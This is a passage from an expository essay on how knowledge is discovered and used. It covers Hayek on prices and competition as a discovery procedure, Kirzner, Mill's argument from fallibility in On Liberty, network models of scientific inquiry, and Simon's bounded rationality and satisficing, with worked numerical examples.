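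Hayek also asked how much people have to know for their plans to fit, and his answer is the most original part of the essay. They need to know only what they are bound to find out while carrying out those plans. A brickmaker who makes too many bricks will find out from the pile in the yard. But suppose another brickmaker's clay would make excellent drainpipes, worth twice as much as the bricks. This brickmaker sells every brick as planned and never learns about the pipes. Everyone's plans fit and nobody sees a reason to change them, but this equilibrium lasts only because the brickmaker is unaware of the pipes. That unawareness also makes it inefficient, whereas a competitive equilibrium in the textbook model uses resources efficiently.

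Hayek argued in the essay that everything economics says about the world depends on hypotheses about learning, yet at the end he doubted that research on how people learn would teach economists anything new. Witt (2011), in *Competition as an Ambiguous Discovery Procedure*, remarks that the essay looks like a prelude to such hypotheses but that none followed. Hayek went on to ask instead which arrangements make the best use of what people already know.

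### What users learn from the price of tin

By 1945 Hayek was calling the source of the difficulty dispersed knowledge, meaning knowledge that many people hold in fragments and nobody holds in full. He had in mind mainly knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", rather than scientific knowledge. Someone may know, for example, that a machine stands idle on Thursdays, or that a steamer is about to sail half empty, which a shipper can fill if he hears of it in time. Statisticians cannot pass this knowledge on, because their totals lump together things that differ in place and quality, and those differences are often what matters for the decision. Hayek concluded, against the advocates of central planning, that the people on the spot should make the decisions. But they know little about the rest of the economy, and they somehow have to fit their plans into it.

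Hayek's example of how prices spread information is tin. If a source of supply fails or somebody finds a new use for the metal, tin becomes scarcer and its price rises, say from 20 to 25 a kilo. A can maker who could replace each kilo with lacquer costing 22 now does so, while an instrument maker whose nearest substitute costs 40 keeps buying tin. The tin therefore stays with those who would find it hardest to replace. The can makers' demand pushes up the price of lacquer, so furniture makers look for another finish for their tables, and the adjustment spreads to substitutes for the substitutes. Hardly any of these people know why tin became scarcer. Hayek wrote that they act as one market because their limited fields of vision overlap enough for information to pass from one to the next.

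The can maker has to know what could be used in place of tin as well as what tin costs, and he can't learn the substitutes from the price. In 1937 Hayek had complained that economists wrote as if people needed to know only prices, when the larger question was how people learn what goods can be made from and used for. The tin example takes that learning for granted.

The price also leaves out the cause, and Hayek thought it significant that the cause does not matter. For small day-to-day economies this is right. It is less right for investment. Suppose that switching to lacquer requires a machine costing 3,000, and that the can maker uses 100 kilos of tin a month. At a saving of 3 a kilo, the machine pays for itself in ten months. If a flooded mine will reopen in the spring, the can maker should put up with dear tin until then. If a new industry has begun using tin for good, the machine is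 a sensible purchase. Today's price is 25 either way. A price for delivery in a year's time would help, but it would be only as good as the forecasts of the people trading at it, some of whom would have to go and find out about the mine. (Grossman and Stiglitz's paradox concerns who would pay for that.)

Hayek claimed only that thousands of strangers "move in the right direction" without anyone ordering them to, not that they adjust perfectly. He called this a marvel, and said he chose the word to shock readers out of taking it for granted.

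### When competing has stopped

In the 1946 lecture he turned to perfect competition, whose textbook definition also requires that all sellers offer an identical product and that anyone may enter the trade. Samuel Johnson's dictionary defined competition as trying to gain what somebody else is trying to gain at the same time. Hayek asked which of the usual ways of doing this are open to a seller under perfect competition and found none, so the model describes a state in which competing has stopped. Advertising is pointless if buyers know everything. Sellers cannot undercut one another if the price is already as low as cost allows, and they cannot improve a product that is identical by definition.

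Before that point, competitors find out two things that the model treats as known. One is the lowest cost at which somebody can make the product; a firm typically discovers that its own costs are too high when a rival sells for less. The other is what buyers want. Buyers also learn which grocer or doctor will serve them best, relying on reputation and past dealings. Hayek noted that a textbook Stigler published that year held that any personal relationship between the parties makes a market less than perfectly competitive.

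An economist could reply that this is only a dispute about a word, since someone comparing the price of grain before and after a tax need not study the days in between. Hayek accepted this for grain, which is standardised and whose traders hear any news quickly. He objected to using the same model as a standard for markets where products differ and people adapt slowly, which he thought included most manufacturing and nearly all personal services. He remarked that building all houses alike to create a perfect market in houses would be no improvement.

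Hayek gave the example of a producer who alone knows how to halve the cost of an article and lowers its price by a quarter. Suppose everyone else makes and sells it for 100, while this producer makes it for 50 and sells it for 75. Buyers pay 25 less than before, and each article takes only half the resources, yet the market is now defective by the standard of perfect competition because the price is 25 above cost. If the authorities had allowed only the established firms to produce, the price would still be 100. Hayek thought this the relevant comparison, since nobody knows how to get the producer to make the discovery and also charge 50 from the first day. He was even fairly relaxed about a monopoly that rests on superior efficiency, provided that it disappears as soon as somebody else does better.

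### A contest whose winner nobody knows

Hayek gave the argument in its most general form in a 1968 lecture. He argued that it would be absurd to hold a race, an examination or a poetry competition if we already knew who would win, and that the same is true of competition in markets. He therefore proposed treating competition as a discovery procedure, a process that reveals facts that would otherwise stay unknown or unused. He held that competition matters *only* because, and in so far as, nobody can predict its results.

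Suppose five bakers each spend 10 on trying a different new loaf. Customers will take to only one of the five, which will be worth 100. Anyone who knew which loaf it was would spend 10 and gain 90. Competition between the bakers costs 50 in total, so it gains 50. If a licensing office instead picks one baker at random to proceed, the average gain is a fifth of 100, less 10, which is 10. Competition looks wasteful compared with the gain of 90, but very good compared with the gain of 10. Hayek called the first comparison judging the market "from the top down" and the second judging it "from the bottom up". He thought only the second was fair, because nobody is omniscient. He conceded that the market produces less than people could if one computer held all their actual and possible knowledge.

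But in a fourth arrangement, someone with a list of the five loaves could try them one at a time and stop at the success, which takes three attempts on average and leaves a gain of 70. This is slower than letting everyone bake at once but otherwise better. The case for competition among the bakers is therefore strongest when nobody has the list because each loaf is known only to the baker who thought of it. Comparing the market with attainable alternatives is a sound rule, but the comparison has to include the good ones. Hayek repeatedly compared it with a trade open only to people the authorities approve, which is about the easiest alternative to beat.

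Hayek also had this missing list in mind when he said that scarcity has to be discovered. Economic theory usually starts from given quantities of scarce goods, as Arrow and Debreu's model does. Hayek objected that people have to learn through competition which things are goods and how scarce or valuable they are. Oil seeping into a salt well was a nuisance until people learned to burn it in lamps. He thought people's abilities have to be discovered in the same way. Much of what a person knows is how to spot certain kinds of opportunity. A person could not write this ability down for a government office, and it becomes useful only once prices show where it is worth looking.

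The word "only" in Hayek's thesis goes too far. A manager may know that a cheaper method exists but avoid the upheaval of adopting it until a rival does. Competition is then useful even though nobody has discovered anything. Hayek played down incentives and said that the main function of prices is to show people what to do, not how hard to work. But in the same lecture he described competition as a kind of impersonal coercion that makes people copy improvements they would rather ignore, and gave this as a reason why so many people dislike it.

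### Whether anyone could test it

Hayek's conclusion about method is harder to accept. He said that the theory of competition "can never be empirically verified" in the cases where it is of interest. We can't measure how thorough a search has been unless we know what there was to find, and if we knew that, we wouldn't need the search. An experimenter could set up an artificial market and hide the facts from the traders, but Hayek thought the result would be "of little interest". We can only check whether societies that use competition discover more than societies that do not, and he believed the history of civilisation emphatically shows that they do. He added that science is in the same position, since nobody can prove scientifically that its methods find what there is to find.

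The argument proves less than it seems to. People test metal detectors by burying coins and seeing how many they find, and then use the detectors in fields where nobody knows what is buried. The economist Vernon Smith had been running laboratory markets on much the same principle before 1968. *The Laboratory as a Discovery Process* (Irwin and Yuengert, 2016) reports that he found Hayek's dismissal astounding. Traders in such a market don't know one another's costs and values, and Hayek's theory doesn't seem to require that the experimenter be ignorant of them too.

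Irwin and Yuengert side with Hayek on one point. Before the session starts, the experimenter has decided what the goods are and what each is worth to whom, which is what competition is supposed to reveal. Laboratory markets can therefore test Hayek's 1945 claim, that prices coordinate people who each know a little, much better than his 1968 claim, that competitors discover goods and uses nobody had thought of. Irwin and Yuengert also suggest that Hayek wanted reasons for relying on competition as a policy. He was sceptical of economic efficiency as a measure, so showing that a market is efficient did not give him such a reason.

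A search can sometimes yield an estimate of what it missed, even when nobody knows the answer. Suppose two proofreaders check a book separately. The first finds 20 errors and the second finds 25, including 10 that the first also found. The second reader caught half of the errors the first one found, so those 25 are probably about half of all the errors in the book, which makes the total roughly 50. Together the readers found 35, so about 15 remain. Rival firms watch each other and look in the same places, so an estimate based on what they find would be shaky. That is a practical difficulty, and it does not show that such an estimate can never be made.

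Hayek's claim can still be tested in principle by comparing societies, but he left himself ways to explain unfavourable results. When we think we have spotted an opportunity that the market missed, he said, we generally find that a government or some private power had blocked it. He also said that fast growth is often a sign of bad policies in the past, because a badly run country has more unused opportunities. Both remarks may well be true. Together they allow a defender of competition to explain slow growth in an open economy and fast growth in a controlled one, much as a defender of Mill's economic man can always blame a disturbing cause. Researchers can avoid this problem by saying beforehand what would count as failure, for example by comparing countries that started equally poor. The history of civilisation is not enough for such a test, because the societies that relied on competition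 also differed from the rest in their laws, their science and much else.

Hayek did sometimes commit himself to claims that could turn out false. In 1946 he recommended studying what happens where governments deliberately suppress competition. In the 1968 lecture he predicted a strong positive correlation between how freely relative wages move and how fast an economy grows, and said he knew of no studies on the question. His argument rules out refuting only the claim that competition finds most of what there is to find. The weaker claim, that it finds more than the alternatives would, is as open to evidence as any other in economics, and it is the one that a policy of relying on competition needs.

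### Searching and noticing

Israel Kirzner, a later economist of the Austrian school, thought that Hayek had not gone far enough. Stigler's buyer knows that a cheaper seller may exist and decides how long to look, whereas the brickmaker with the good clay is not looking for anything. In *Entrepreneurial Discovery and the Competitive Market Process*, Kirzner (1997) reserved the word "discovery" for cases like the brickmaker's, in which an alert person notices a chance of profit that earlier mistakes had created and nobody had suspected. Nobody can calculate how much to spend on finding such a chance without some idea of what there is to find. The economist Klein explains the point in terms of optimisation. A person may be solving one problem and fail to notice a better one within reach. A perfect optimiser solves the problem it has as well as possible, but nothing in its calculations leads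 it to replace that problem with another.

In an essay on knowledge problems, Kirzner also distinguished two kinds of error. Over-optimistic errors make plans fail. A seller who holds out for 120 when nobody will pay more than 100 is left with the goods and learns from it. Over-pessimistic errors leave a profit unnoticed. If a seller accepts 80 when buyers across the river would pay 100, both parties to the sale do what they planned, and neither is disappointed. Hayek's 1937 account of learning does not cover this second kind of error, which lasts until some third person realises that one can buy at 80 and sell at 100.

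Kirzner charged that Hayek's own agent is still a maximiser. He called such agents "Robbinsian", after Lionel Robbins, who defined economics as the study of how people allot scarce means among given ends. *Lionel Robbins* (2009), an article that questions whether Kirzner read Robbins fairly, reports his view that these agents only take prices as they find them and cannot even lower a price when unsold stock piles up, and that a theory built on them can at best describe equilibrium. According to a contribution to Liberty Matters (2017), an online discussion series, Kirzner also thought they could not learn from their mistakes, because he attributed all learning to a separate, entrepreneurial element in human action.

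The charge fits the users of tin, who see a price of 25 and work out their best response. Hayek never says who first thought of asking for 25. The charge fits his shipper much less well, and it hardly fits his 1968 lecture, where the knowledge that matters is largely an ability to spot opportunities.

Kirzner's alternative also has a gap. Mario Rizzo, also in Liberty Matters (2017), objects that Kirzner tried to derive the market's tendency towards equilibrium from people acting with a purpose, when Hayek had shown that this requires evidence about how they learn and pass on what they know. Calling people alert doesn't provide that evidence. Some alert people will think they see opportunities that don't exist, and if there are enough of them, their trades will push prices away from equilibrium as often as towards it.

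### Discoveries that ruin other people's plans

Hayek said that if competition brings out facts people did not expect, it must disappoint those who planned on something else. He compared the market to a system with negative feedback, such as a thermostat, in which each departure sets off a correction. People's expectations come to agree because some of them have been disappointed. For example, brickmakers who cannot sell their bricks make fewer, and plans that had clashed begin to fit together.

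Witt objects that this covers only part of what competitors discover. Some of it is what he calls situational knowledge, about which plans can go ahead given present scarcities. The rest is new technological knowledge, about products and methods that did not exist before. Hayek mentioned in the lecture that he was leaving technology aside, but Witt thinks this omits the discoveries that make people's plans less compatible. A successful innovation creates new profits and attracts imitators, and the change reinforces itself for a time.

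In the earlier example, a new method cut the cost of an article from 100 to 50. Another firm had built a factory the year before, expecting the price to stay near 100. Its plan agreed with everybody else's, and it could not have found a mistake by studying existing prices, but the new method makes its factory nearly worthless. In 1937 Hayek had treated an invention as an outside disturbance, like bad weather. But if firms compete by inventing, the disturbances come from the same process that is supposed to bring plans into line. Whether plans fit together better over time then depends on whether people adapt faster than they innovate, and Hayek gave no reason to expect that they always will.

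None of this shows that the innovation was bad. Buyers save 25 on every article, and the freed resources can go to other uses. But the gains and losses fall on different people, and Witt adds that a new product may damage health or the environment in ways nobody could have foreseen, because it is new.

Hayek's reply to the losers was severe. He argued that people learn from prices that their work has become more or less important, for reasons that have nothing to do with merit, and that protecting every group from decline would block the adjustments on which the average income depends. He regarded most appeals to "social justice" as requests for such protection. Witt suggests another reason why majorities vote to support people who lose their livelihoods, which is that voters cannot tell whether the next innovation will destroy their own. On this reading, the support is insurance against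 the same unpredictability of competition that Hayek himself assumed.

Hayek himself went some way towards such insurance, though only as a temporary measure to get unions to accept flexible wages. At the end of the 1968 lecture he proposed that employers as a body guarantee workers as a body their previous total real wages for a year, plus a share of any increase in profits. Each group of workers would draw five-sixths of its earlier wage monthly. The rest would be divided among the groups according to how profits had changed in their firms and industries. The following year, each group would draw five-sixths of what it had received in the previous one. The workers' average income would be safe, but those in a declining trade could lose up to a sixth of their pay each year.

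## Mill: fallible minds need open contest

A brickmaker who overestimates demand soon has a yard full of unsold bricks. Someone with a mistaken view of religion, or of how to bring up children, may never see a consequence they could trace back to the mistake. Mill was mainly concerned with beliefs of this second kind in *On Liberty* (1859). He thought people correct them by arguing with those who disagree, so a society that silences dissenters loses its means of finding out where it is wrong. He started from fallibility, the possibility that any belief, however well supported or confidently held, is mistaken. He observed that everybody admits to being fallible in general, but few take precautions against it. Most trust the opinion of the world around them, although the same causes that made a man a Churchman in London would have made him a Buddhist in Peking.

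### What silencing an opinion costs

The argument of chapter 2 runs roughly as follows:

1. Any opinion may be false, including one that nearly everybody feels certain of.
2. So an opinion that someone wants to silence may be true, partly true or false.
3. If it is true, silencing it keeps people in error.
4. If it is partly true, silencing it deprives people of the part that the accepted opinion leaves out.
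5. If it is false, silencing it means that those who hold the true opinion never have to defend it. They forget the reasons for it, and in time they forget what it means.
6. Therefore silencing an opinion has a cost, whichever of these it is.

Mill's example for the third premise is the Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius. He thought no ruler had better grounds for trusting his own judgment, yet Marcus Aurelius persecuted the Christians because he sincerely believed their religion would dissolve society. Mill also denied that truth always survives persecution. He wrote that the Reformation broke out at least twenty times before Luther, and that the authorities put it down each time. He thought the only advantage of a true opinion is that later generations will probably rediscover it, perhaps in more favorable circumstances.

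Mill believed that opposing opinions most often each hold part of the truth. Educated people in the eighteenth century admired civilisation and thought themselves far superior to the ancients. Mill thought they were closer to the truth than their critic Rousseau, but Rousseau had noticed something they had missed, that an artificial society can corrupt people. He even considered it useful that such critics exaggerate, because one-sided people are usually the most energetic and the hardest to ignore.

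The fifth premise is less secure. Mill accepted that students of geometry can understand a proof without meeting anyone who denies it, since there is nothing to be said on the other side. He also expected and welcomed a steady growth in the number of undisputed truths, and he wanted teachers to invent a substitute for live opponents, such as Socrates's questioning. If a substitute works, the fifth premise is a reason for better teaching and only a weak reason for tolerating error. Mill's partial answer was that we should hear arguments from people who believe them, since a teacher playing devil's advocate can raise only the objections he or she has thought of.

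Even if we grant all its premises, the argument shows only that silencing people does some harm, and that harm might sometimes be justified. Mill himself thought so in one kind of case. He would let a newspaper print that corn-dealers starve the poor, but would allow the authorities to punish someone who said it to an angry mob outside a corn-dealer's house.

### Acting on beliefs that may be wrong

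Mill raised an objection to his own argument. Governments levy taxes and fight wars based on fallible judgments, and nobody concludes that they should stop. If they may act on their best beliefs there, why may they not ban an opinion they honestly think harmful?

Mill replied that this would be "assuming very much more". We may presume that an opinion is true because people have had every opportunity to refute it and have failed, but assuming that it is true in order to stop them from trying is quite different. We are entitled to act on an opinion only because people are free to contradict it.

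For example, suppose a town council is 90 per cent sure that its water is safe. If the water were contaminated, independent chemists would discover and publish the fact within a year with probability 0.8. If it is safe, they will report nothing. After a year without a report, the council can be 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2), or about 98 per cent, sure. But if the council bans the publication of water tests, it will hear nothing whether or not the water is safe, so after a year it will still be only 90 per cent sure. The council may pipe the water to people's houses in either case, but with the ban it has less evidence that doing so is safe.

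Mill's slogan was that all silencing of discussion is an "assumption of infallibility", but the arithmetic supports his reply better than the slogan does. A censor might admit a small chance of error but judge the danger of the opinion to be greater. Mill answered that assuming infallibility meant deciding a question for other people without letting them hear the other side, not feeling sure of the answer. That makes the slogan true more or less by definition, so it adds little to the case against the censor. Mill's better point was that the danger of an opinion is also a matter of opinion, so the censor needs critics to test that judgment too. Still, the case for hearing one more critic is weaker after fifty years of clean water tests than after one year.

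Mill also thought that people need discussion as well as experience, because facts can rarely be understood without interpretation. More records could not have corrected the street vendor's misspecified model of the weather, but a rival who remarked that rain tends to follow rain would have helped at once. Much of the critic's role, in Mill's account, is to supply hypotheses that other people have not considered.

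### Experiments of living, and the limits of custom

In chapter 3, Mill extended the argument from opinions to conduct. He argued that people should be free to try different ways of life, as long as they bear the risk themselves, so that everyone can see in practice what each is worth. He called these trials "experiments of living". He thought customs deserve some deference because they are evidence of what other people have learned. But those people's experience may have been narrow, or they may have misread it, and a custom that suits most people may not suit everyone.

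Mill also valued choice because people develop their judgment only by choosing, a reason that doesn't depend on discovery. Someone who follows custom merely because it is custom gets no practice. Mill imagined automatons that could build houses, fight battles and even say prayers, and thought that exchanging living people for them would be a considerable loss. So choice would still have value even if an adviser knew exactly which life would suit each person. Mill could not have agreed with Hayek that there would be little case for liberty if people were omniscient.

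Mill's historical evidence is poor. He contrasted a varied and improving Europe with a uniform and stationary China, and attributed Europe's improvement to its variety. The comparison has the same fault as Hayek's appeal to the history of civilisation, because the societies also differed in many other ways.

Mill had argued in his *Principles of Political Economy* (1848) that political economy can be a science only because of competition, since economists can find laws for the prices and wages that competition determines. But he thought English economists exaggerated how much it does determine. Custom had fixed most rents for most of history, and it still fixed the fees of doctors and barristers. Shops in the same town charged different prices for the same article, which Mill put down partly to buyers' indolence and Stigler later explained by the cost of search. Where competition did operate,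 Mill valued its effect on character and wrote that protecting people from it protects them in idleness and mental dullness.

Mill held in the same book that people are usually the best judges of their own interest, but he made exceptions. One is education, because those who need it most are often the least able to judge its worth. Another is a commitment for life, because the presumption in favour of people's judgment rests on present, personal experience, and someone making such a commitment is guessing about a distant future. The presumption therefore depends on what people have been in a position to learn.

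### Where Mill and Hayek part

Mill wrote in *On Liberty* that the most ordinary person knows their own feelings and circumstances immeasurably better than anyone else can. This is close to Hayek's idea of dispersed knowledge. Hayek (2011) wrote in *The Constitution of Liberty*, first published in 1960, that the classical argument for tolerance, as Mill and others stated it, rests on our ignorance. Both men wanted many people to try different things because nobody can say in advance who is right.

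But Mill and Hayek had different kinds of knowledge in mind. Mill was thinking chiefly of general truths, such as whether a religion is true or a form of government is good. These stay the same for generations, and people can write them down and argue about them. Hayek was typically thinking of facts such as a machine standing idle on Thursdays, which are useless by the time anyone has debated them. Prices, however, do not reveal that a moral doctrine is mistaken.

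The way people learn of their mistakes differs too. A firm that loses money must change or close, even if no one, including its owner, understands why. Criticism can explain what is wrong, but only to someone who listens, and Mill admitted that free discussion often makes committed partisans more extreme. He thought the "calmer and more disinterested bystander" benefits. So his contest needs an audience that can weigh both sides, an ability he considered rare.

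Mill defended free trade on separate grounds from his principle of liberty. He wrote that trade is a social act, which society is entitled to regulate, and that free trade is justified because sellers provide good, cheap products when buyers can go elsewhere. Hayek complained that people who praise intellectual freedom above freedom of action mistake the top of a building for the whole. He argued that new ideas arise when people do things in new ways, and that discussion only sorts and refines them. His complaint applies to readers who stop at Mill's second chapter, on freedom of discussion, but hardly to the third chapter, which defends people's freedom to try different ways of living.

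Their sharpest disagreement was about custom. Mill saw the "despotism of custom" as the standing obstacle to improvement. Hayek thought a custom may contain the results of many generations of trial and error that nobody can put into words, so a person who follows only rules that can be justified will throw away useful knowledge. He thought a successful free society would always be largely bound by tradition. But he also wanted customs to change, and relied on individuals to break rules and brave their neighbours' censure. Mill thought such censure could stop people from experimenting at all, and said that employers who will not hire a heretic might as well imprison him. Which of them is right must depend on how heavy the censure is, since Hayek's mechanism works when dissenters lose a few dinner invitations but not when they lose their livelihoods.

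Hayek also accused Mill of bringing economic man into British liberal thought. He distinguished two traditions. The evolutionary one, which included David Hume and Adam Smith, regarded institutions as the unplanned result of experience, while the rationalist one expected reason to design them. Economic man did not originally belong to the evolutionary tradition, he wrote, and was explicitly introduced "only by the younger Mill". The earlier British philosophers thought people were lazy and wasteful by nature and economised only because circumstances made them.

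Hayek is referring to Mill's 1836 essay on method. The editor of the 2011 edition quotes the economist Joseph Persky, who found that Mill never used the term "economic man" and that it came from his critics. The earliest use Persky identified was in 1888, when John Kells Ingram mocked Mill's political economy for dealing with imaginary "economic men". This correction doesn't refute the substance of Hayek's charge, because Mill did describe such an agent. But Mill's agent dislikes work and craves costly pleasures now, which makes him nearly as lazy and wasteful as Hayek's earlier philosophers thought people were. Mill also didn't expect the abstraction to settle policy. *Mill on Political Economy* (Bladen, 1965) quotes the preface to the *Principles*, where Mill says that perhaps no practical questions, except on matters of mere detail, can be decided on economic premises alone.

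Other scholars dispute Hayek's reading of the tradition more broadly. In Farrant's collection *Hayek, Mill, and the Liberal Tradition* (2011), they argue that Hayek neglected themes that mattered greatly to both Smith and Mill, such as sympathy between people. On ignorance, Hayek's charge applies to Mill's 1836 essay but not to *On Liberty*, because Mill's whole argument there assumes that people are often wrong and do not know where.

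### Inquirers in a network

Mill gave historical examples but no way to measure how much disagreement a community needs. Philosophers of science have since studied the question with a model called the two-armed bandit, in which a person repeatedly chooses between two options, at least one of which has an unknown average payoff, and can learn about an option only by choosing it. In *The communication structure of epistemic communities* (2007), the philosopher Kevin Zollman placed many such people in a network where each sees their own results and those of their neighbours. He found that a community of scientists is sometimes more reliable when its members know less about one another's results, although it then takes longer to agree.

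For example, suppose every doctor knows that an established treatment cures half of all patients. A new treatment cures either 60 per cent or 40 per cent, and doctors can find out which only by using it. In fact it cures 60 per cent. Each doctor starts with odds of 1.2 to 1 that it cures 60 per cent, and gives each patient whichever treatment looks better at the time. A perfect optimiser might keep using a treatment that looked worse in order to learn something that would help later patients, but Zollman's inquirers consider only the next result. Each cure with the new treatment multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each failure divides them by 1.5. If the first patient is not cured, the odds drop to 0.8 to 1, so the doctor goes back to the old treatment and learns nothing more about the new one.

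A doctor working alone gives up as soon as failures outnumber cures, and the chance that this ever happens is 0.4/0.6, or two thirds. In a second case, three doctors each treat one patient per round.

| | Chance that all three give up the better treatment |
|---|---|
| They pool every result after each round | 0.54 |
| They work separately | 0.30 |

When the doctors pool their results, one bad run at the start discourages all of them. When they work separately, each has their own luck, and there is a 70 per cent chance that at least one persists with the better treatment and builds up a long record of success. This helps the group only if the doctors eventually compare notes, so that the successful doctor's record persuades the others. Until then, each doctor has just a one-in-three chance of staying with the better treatment, compared with 46 per cent if they had pooled their results.

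Zollman called this temporary disagreement transient diversity. In *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (Zollman, 2009), he showed that a community can maintain it either by limiting information or by having members with extreme initial beliefs. A doctor who begins at odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the new treatment gives it up only after eight more failures than cures, and if the treatment is in fact better, the chance of that is about 4 per cent. But if it cured only 40 per cent, this doctor would try it on 40 patients on average before giving up, and about four fewer of them would recover than with the old treatment. Zollman also found that stubborn inquirers who hear little of one another go on disagreeing indefinitely.

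His historical example was research into the cause of stomach ulcers. A large study in 1954, which used an unsuitable stain, found no bacteria in samples from patients' stomachs, and most researchers dropped the idea that bacteria were responsible. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived the idea in the 1980s, and it proved correct.

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, varied the settings of Zollman's models and found that less communication helped only in a narrow range, where the problem is hard because there are few inquirers, each gathers little evidence, and the options are nearly equal. In the example of the doctors, if each treats 100 patients before reconsidering, a doctor working alone gives up the better treatment only about 2 per cent of the time. Three who pool their results almost never do, so separating them would not help.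 Since a real community can seldom tell which kind of problem it faces, these results do not justify telling scientists to talk less. Rosenstock and colleagues do think that transient diversity itself is valuable across the models.

Later work has mostly been about the drawbacks of keeping people disagreeing. Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, point out that the mechanisms that sustain disagreement can also delay agreement on a theory that works. Another network study, *The Mix Matters*, examines what happens when scientists move their beliefs towards those of colleagues who disagree. In its simulations, this harms inquiry when the scientists always pursue the hypothesis they think most likely, but not when they also explore others. Zollman (2025), in a survey of the field, describes the relation between networks and belief as quite complex,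 with a few general lessons.

These models support the part of Mill's argument that concerns true opinions which look false at first. They don't support censorship, even where less communication helps, because the separated doctors can still use the new treatment, whereas a ban on it would guarantee that nobody discovered its merits. The models don't address partial truth or whether people understand what they believe. The doctors also have an easier task than Mill's inquirers, because they all have the right hypothesis in mind from the start, report honestly and want to know the answer.

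### When the audience wants something else

Alvin Goldman and James Cox dropped the assumption that people mainly want the truth. In *Speech, Truth, and the Free Market for Ideas* (1996), they argued that economic theory does not imply that people will end up with the most true beliefs when market forces alone regulate speech. Even a perfectly competitive market is efficient only relative to what buyers want and can pay for, and it does not maximise the amount or quality of any particular good.

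Suppose readers will pay 3 for a flattering story and 2 for an accurate one, and the stories cost 1 and 1.5 to produce. Publishers earn 2 on the flattering story and 0.5 on the accurate one, so they print the flattering one, and competition lowers its price. By the usual economic standard, this is not a market failure. Real markets in information also have defects that economists do count as failures. Readers often cannot check a report even after buying it, and most of the harm from a misinformed voter falls on other people.

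This criticism does not easily apply to Mill, who kept free trade separate from free discussion and called it "idle sentimentality" to think that truth has an inherent power to prevail over persecution. But he did rely on bystanders who attend to both sides, and publishers competing for readers have no particular reason to encourage people to do that. Goldman and Cox compared the free market in speech with the adversarial system used in courts, where both parties must get a hearing and rules govern what they may present. Mill's description of a judge hearing an advocate for each side is closer to the court system.

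A government would not necessarily do better by deciding which opinions people may hear, since officials are fallible and may have their own reasons to prefer flattery. Mill accepted milder rules, such as state action against fraud by adulteration. He also thought the state could require sellers to label poisons, because a buyer "cannot wish not to know" that the thing is dangerous. Such a label gives the buyer more information without preventing anyone from disputing it.

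## Agents with limited time and computation

Reading, remembering and calculating take time and effort, but the theory of the perfect optimiser assumes they take none. The American social scientist Herbert Simon built a theory of choice for agents with limited time and computation. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (Simon, 1955), he wrote that there was "a complete lack of evidence" that people facing decisions of any complexity can do, or actually do, the computations the standard theory requires. His alternative is now known as bounded rationality, a term that first appeared in 1957, according to Competition Policy International.

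### Good enough

Simon's agent divides outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory ones instead of ranking them all. The dividing line is its aspiration level. For example, a man selling a house might regard any offer of $15,000 or more as satisfactory. He considers offers as they arrive and takes the first that is high enough, without asking whether a later one would be higher. Simon named this satisficing in 1956. The aspiration level rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find, so a seller with no takers at $15,000 eventually accepts less. A more persistent agent relies more on looking for options it had not considered and less on lowering its aspiration level.

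Unlike Savage's agent, this one doesn't need complete preferences. Someone comparing jobs by salary, climate and prestige can set a minimum for each and take the first job that passes, without deciding how much salary a warmer climate is worth. The agent can also need far less calculation. Simon estimated that the next sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game, eight by each player, can go about 10²⁴ ways. He looked for a line that led to a clearly won position instead of scoring every line, and had to examine fewer than 100 lines in each of the two positions he tried.

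*From substantive to procedural rationality* (Simon, 1976) later distinguished two senses of "rational". Behaviour is substantively rational if it suits the agent's goals in the circumstances, however the agent chose it, and procedurally rational if it results from appropriate deliberation. A vendor who picks the day's stock by tossing a coin may happen to make the substantively rational choice, but the choice is not procedurally rational. A vendor who weighs the evidence well is procedurally rational even if the choice turns out to be wrong.

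The distinction matters most when a right answer exists but is out of reach. A salesman who wants the shortest round trip through 20 cities has about 60 million billion routes to choose from, and a computer that checked a billion of them a second would need almost two years. What he can use is a method that finds a good route by this evening. (Cleverer methods have since found the shortest routes through many thousands of cities. They are improvements in procedure, since the right answers were the same all along.)

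In his Nobel lecture, Simon (1978) pointed out that one can satisfice in two ways, by finding the best solution for a simplified world or a satisfactory solution for a more realistic one. Much of what businesses call optimisation is satisficing of the first kind. For example, when Simon and three colleagues planned production for factories, they assumed that all costs were quadratic, which made the best plan easy to compute. They believed that the best plan for the model would be a good plan for the factory, though they didn't believe that real costs were quadratic.

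### Where to stop a search

Satisficing sounds like settling for second best, but for one problem it is exactly optimal. When prices are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and each quote costs 0.02, Stigler's buyer does better to take the first price of 0.20 or less than to collect six quotes. To compare cut-offs, call the highest acceptable price *R*. A quote is acceptable with probability *R*, so the buyer needs 1/*R* quotes on average, and the accepted price averages *R*/2. The expected total cost is

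*C*(*R*) = *R*/2 + 0.02/*R*.

For a buyer who has just heard a price of exactly *R*, one more quote saves *R*²/2 in expectation. At the best cut-off, this saving equals the cost of the quote, so *R*²/2 = 0.02 and *R* = 0.20. The expected total cost is also 0.20. The textbook chapter *13.5 Search* explains that the best cut-off always equals the expected total cost of buying, because a buyer who refuses a price has to start again and can expect to pay that total. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, proved that a rule of this kind remains optimal when sellers differ and each has its own known price distribution.

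| Cut-off | Average number of quotes | Average price paid | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 10 | 0.05 | 0.250 |
| 0.20 | 5 | 0.10 | 0.200 |
| 0.30 | 3.3 | 0.15 | 0.217 |
| 0.40 | 2.5 | 0.20 | 0.250 |
| 0.60 | 1.7 | 0.30 | 0.333 |

The buyer doesn't have to get the cut-off exactly right either. Any cut-off between 0.10 and 0.40 costs at most 0.25, while collecting six quotes costs 0.263, so a buyer with a rough cut-off does better than one who calculates in advance the best number of quotes to collect.

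But even a rough standard requires some idea of what prices are like. If they actually lie between 0.4 and 0.6, the best cut-off is about 0.49, and a buyer who insists on 0.20 never buys anything. Simon recognised this problem in 1955. In an appendix, he worked out the best acceptance price for the man selling his house, and noted that the man would need virtually complete information about the offers he could expect in every later period to calculate it. Simon thought that a seller without that information would start with a high price, watch the offers and adjust the price. He later complained that Stigler had poured the theory of search back into the "old bottle" of utility maximisation.

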